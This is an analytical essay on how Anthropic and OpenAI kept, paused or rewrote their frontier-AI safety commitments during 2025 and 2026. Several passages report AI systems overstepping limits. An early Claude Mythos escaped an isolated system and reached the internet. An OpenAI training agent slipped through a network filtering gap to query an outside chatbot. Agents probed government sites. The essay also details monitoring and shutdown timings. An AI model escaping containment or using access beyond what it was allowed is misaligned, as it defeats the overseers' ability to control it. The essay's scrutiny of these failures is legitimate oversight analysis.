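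Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 to its operations as reasonable. Its researchers had reported in January 2025 that an experimental version of the classifiers added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model. The expense was therefore probably noticeable, but Anthropic still sold Opus 4.

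The policy is the most likely cause of this step. It specified what Anthropic had to do, no scandal had forced the company to act, and neither SB 53 nor the European duties applied yet. But Anthropic kept its promise partly by narrowing it. Eight days before the launch, it amended the policy so that its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

OpenAI outlined similar preparations in June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology. Both companies had safeguards that worked reasonably well and could keep selling their models. Keeping to a threshold is much harder when no such safeguard exists.

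### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, only to a limited group of organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic gave up revenue from its strongest model, though it gained publicity and closer ties with some large customers.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos. The version then in force set thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research, but none for hacking. The sabotage threshold might have been relevant, since KQED reports that an early version of Mythos escaped from an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then found a way to the wider internet. But Anthropic's plan for that threshold was to describe the model's abilities,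 its monitoring and the remaining risk in its published reports.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because its hacking ability was dangerous. The company may also have wanted to avoid the lawsuits that anyone selling such a tool to everyone can expect after the first serious attack. Anthropic could have lifted the restriction at any time without amending its policy.

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities later that year. Its framework explains this decision better, because it requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model with such abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restriction would also block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own security flaws.

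### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its use of frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

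At that point OpenAI had not said that any of its models might be Critical for cyberattacks, the level at which its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some experts told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. OpenAI first acknowledged that Astra might be Critical on 7 August. It then applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model, and a significant amount of that work was still on hold on 18 August. The incident therefore explains why OpenAI stopped, while the framework may help explain why it kept some of the Astra work on hold for longer.

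The incident also exposed a weakness in plans based on capability thresholds, whose safeguards fail if the developer recognizes a dangerous ability too late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The Critical threshold was also a smaller obstacle to release than its wording suggests. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The announcement came 27 days after the company first said that the model might be Critical.

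This may not have breached the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The company had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached Critical, so it had to work out what a Critical model required while preparing to sell Astra.

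### The second pause, from 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network's filtering and sent questions through it to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

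That was slow by OpenAI's own standard. Under the rules it had announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers likely violations of a critical security boundary, and an agent reaching the internet from an offline environment seems a good example, though OpenAI could argue that this alert did not qualify.

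OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its central assumption had failed, so OpenAI could no longer use it to justify continuing.

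Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first halted only the affected run and widened the pause on 25 September. If so, most of the work stopped for about six days.

Of OpenAI's two pauses, this one owed more to a written safety argument, but that argument was internal. The published framework did not say that OpenAI would halt all frontier training if its containment failed. OpenAI also faced other strong pressures that week. Condon notes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and California's attorney general served his subpoena at the end of the month. The federal government was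 not demanding a halt, and President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On 23 October, three weeks after training restarted, it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it used its own models to look for ways out of the new environment.

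Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented behavior that might require a pause in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The argument was not very convincing, because Anthropic's models had already broken into other organizations' systems and it too paused some training that summer.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

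The promise always had an exception, which grew with each major revision. In 2023 Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In the 2024 version, it said that it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The February 2026 version removed the general promise and kept only two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying its work:

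- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until it matches their precautions.

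"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic and two rivals, one careful and one reckless, were all about to build such a model, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the reckless rival could not make a strong safety argument. Anthropic has promised only to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, and it need not delay its work to do so. A close race with at least one careless competitor is plausible, and it is the situation in which cutting corners would be most tempting.

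Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix containing these commitments.

The February revision also added some precise promises, such as the schedule for risk reports. When Anthropic determines that a model it has started using internally could pose significantly greater risks than its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of that model. It must also follow the safeguards described in its reports or disclose where it departed from them. The revision thus replaced a promise about what Anthropic would do in a crisis with several about what it would disclose. Outsiders can check these more easily, but Anthropic can keep all of them without ever withholding a model.

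### What OpenAI changed

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still Critical after safeguards. A table in the 2025 version requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is easier than reducing the risk. Another passage requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI did not drop the older idea entirely.

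The 2025 version also introduced the clause on careless rivals, which lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI scored eight and the rival three. The clause would let OpenAI drop to four, provided it also judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If every developer had such a clause, all the others could lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one.

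OpenAI has not announced using the clause. It may rarely need to use it, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when that risk affects an ordinary decision.

OpenAI described a different approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, during the second pause. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. This goes further than the 2025 framework, which requires safeguards during development mainly for models at or near the Critical level. But OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

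OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, it has no internet access. Once staff use it, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behavior and on monitoring. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training the model or decide not to release it. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose that the company publish an account of an incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

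OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is an improvement, but it doesn't shorten the time staff take to give the order. In September, two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run, and a faster shutdown would have helped only if staff had decided to use it sooner.

### Did four developers abandon their promises to pause?

The latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The companies' documents mostly support this, although the changes differ in size and date.

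| Developer | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development while a model's risk remains Critical after safeguards | 2025: halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards; may lower its requirements because of a rival |
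| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development of a model at its "critical" level | Weakened or abandoned by mid-2026, according to the Index |

"Abandoned" comes closest to describing what Anthropic did, since it replaced its general promise with much narrower ones. When the Index appeared, OpenAI's framework still included a duty to halt, so "weakened" is fairer. Google DeepMind's original promise was already loose because it let the company take other precautions instead of halting. KQED reports the Index's conclusion about Meta but not the wording behind it, so the finding is less certain for Meta.

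All four companies also promised in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise makes no exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may take its rivals' models into account when setting them.

### Reasons for rewriting a promise

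Anthropic gives three main reasons for its revision, and the first is that the evidence about risk is unclear. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. A pause that depends on a clear threshold works badly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

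Anthropic also argues that it might be unable to meet the stricter requirements at higher levels alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a think tank, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

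The remaining reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require safeguards as the dangers became clear, but they moved slowly, and it describes the political climate as "anti-regulatory". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government measures that change the leading developers' incentives, combined with collective action by those developers.

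Critics answer that a promise to pause is supposed to involve sacrifice. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if it could not secure a dangerous model, and on this view the promise existed for exactly that situation. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

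People also disagree about whether Anthropic had ever bound itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an acknowledgement that people could easily think Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One participant replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The policy's text had always allowed amendments, so Anthropic did not break its rules by changing them, but people who joined or defended the company because of what its employees told them still have reason to feel misled.

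The timing fits both accounts. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Its critics say that promises are dropped just before they would start to constrain developers.

The collective-action argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. OpenAI stopped important work twice in 2026 and still released its most capable model in September, so a leading developer can evidently survive a pause of days or weeks. A pause until somebody invented adequate security could last years, and a less careful competitor might well take the lead in that time. Anthropic made almost all of its promises to delay depend on its rivals, although it could have dropped only the open-ended promise and kept one to pause briefly while it fixed identified problems.

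### What the law requires when a plan changes

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code forbids a developer from weakening its plan. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so it could adopt a weaker framework on 1 March, release a model under it on 8 March, and disclose the change on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied at release, but the law doesn't settle the point.

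Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter in this respect because the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, though it could amend that promise too.

The EU Code gives a developer less room to change its plan. A signatory must log its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office, and that version must still contain measurable risk tiers. A company could therefore raise the test score at which a tier begins, but it could not delete its tiers. The AI Office could demand a correction if it thought the new framework no longer met the company's duties under the AI Act. How far the Code restricts developers depends largely on whether officials compare the two versions closely and are willing to object.

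Developers have also left themselves room to revise the documents they wrote for these laws. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will update the text as its "processes and regulatory requirements change". Under that wording, OpenAI could revise the framework to match weaker processes.

### Does legal force make plans vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's documents are consistent with that incentive. OpenAI promises less in its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 makes binding, than in its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The newer document drops the commitment to halt development at the highest level of hacking ability.

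However, OpenAI also kept the older framework. The law gave OpenAI a reason to write a second, less demanding document, but it did not make the older one vaguer. Anthropic likewise keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal documents, and it declined to adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in that policy.

xAI offers some further support for the claim, because it softened its draft promise to notify law enforcement in August 2025, weeks after signing the EU Code's safety chapter. But its finished framework also contained numerical thresholds, so xAI did not become vaguer about everything.

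Competition is enough to explain why companies weakened their promises to pause, and the timing suggests that new laws were not the cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their promises in early 2025, before California enacted SB 53 and before the European duties began. Anthropic removed its general promise after SB 53 took effect, but that promise was part of a voluntary policy that the law does not enforce, and Anthropic cited competition and the absence of regulation as its reasons. Companies may have anticipated new laws or worried about lawsuits over voluntary promises, but none has said so.

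Legal danger did not always make companies less specific. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, with its 35-second limit, two days after California sued the company over its safety practices. The document mostly describes what OpenAI already does. A description commits a company to less than a promise about a future model does, and the company's lawyers can check its accuracy before publication.

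These few texts therefore support only a limited version of the claim. Binding law seems to encourage developers to keep their most demanding promises out of the documents that regulators can enforce. Developers were already weakening the promises in their voluntary plans without it, and there is little evidence that it caused them to do so.
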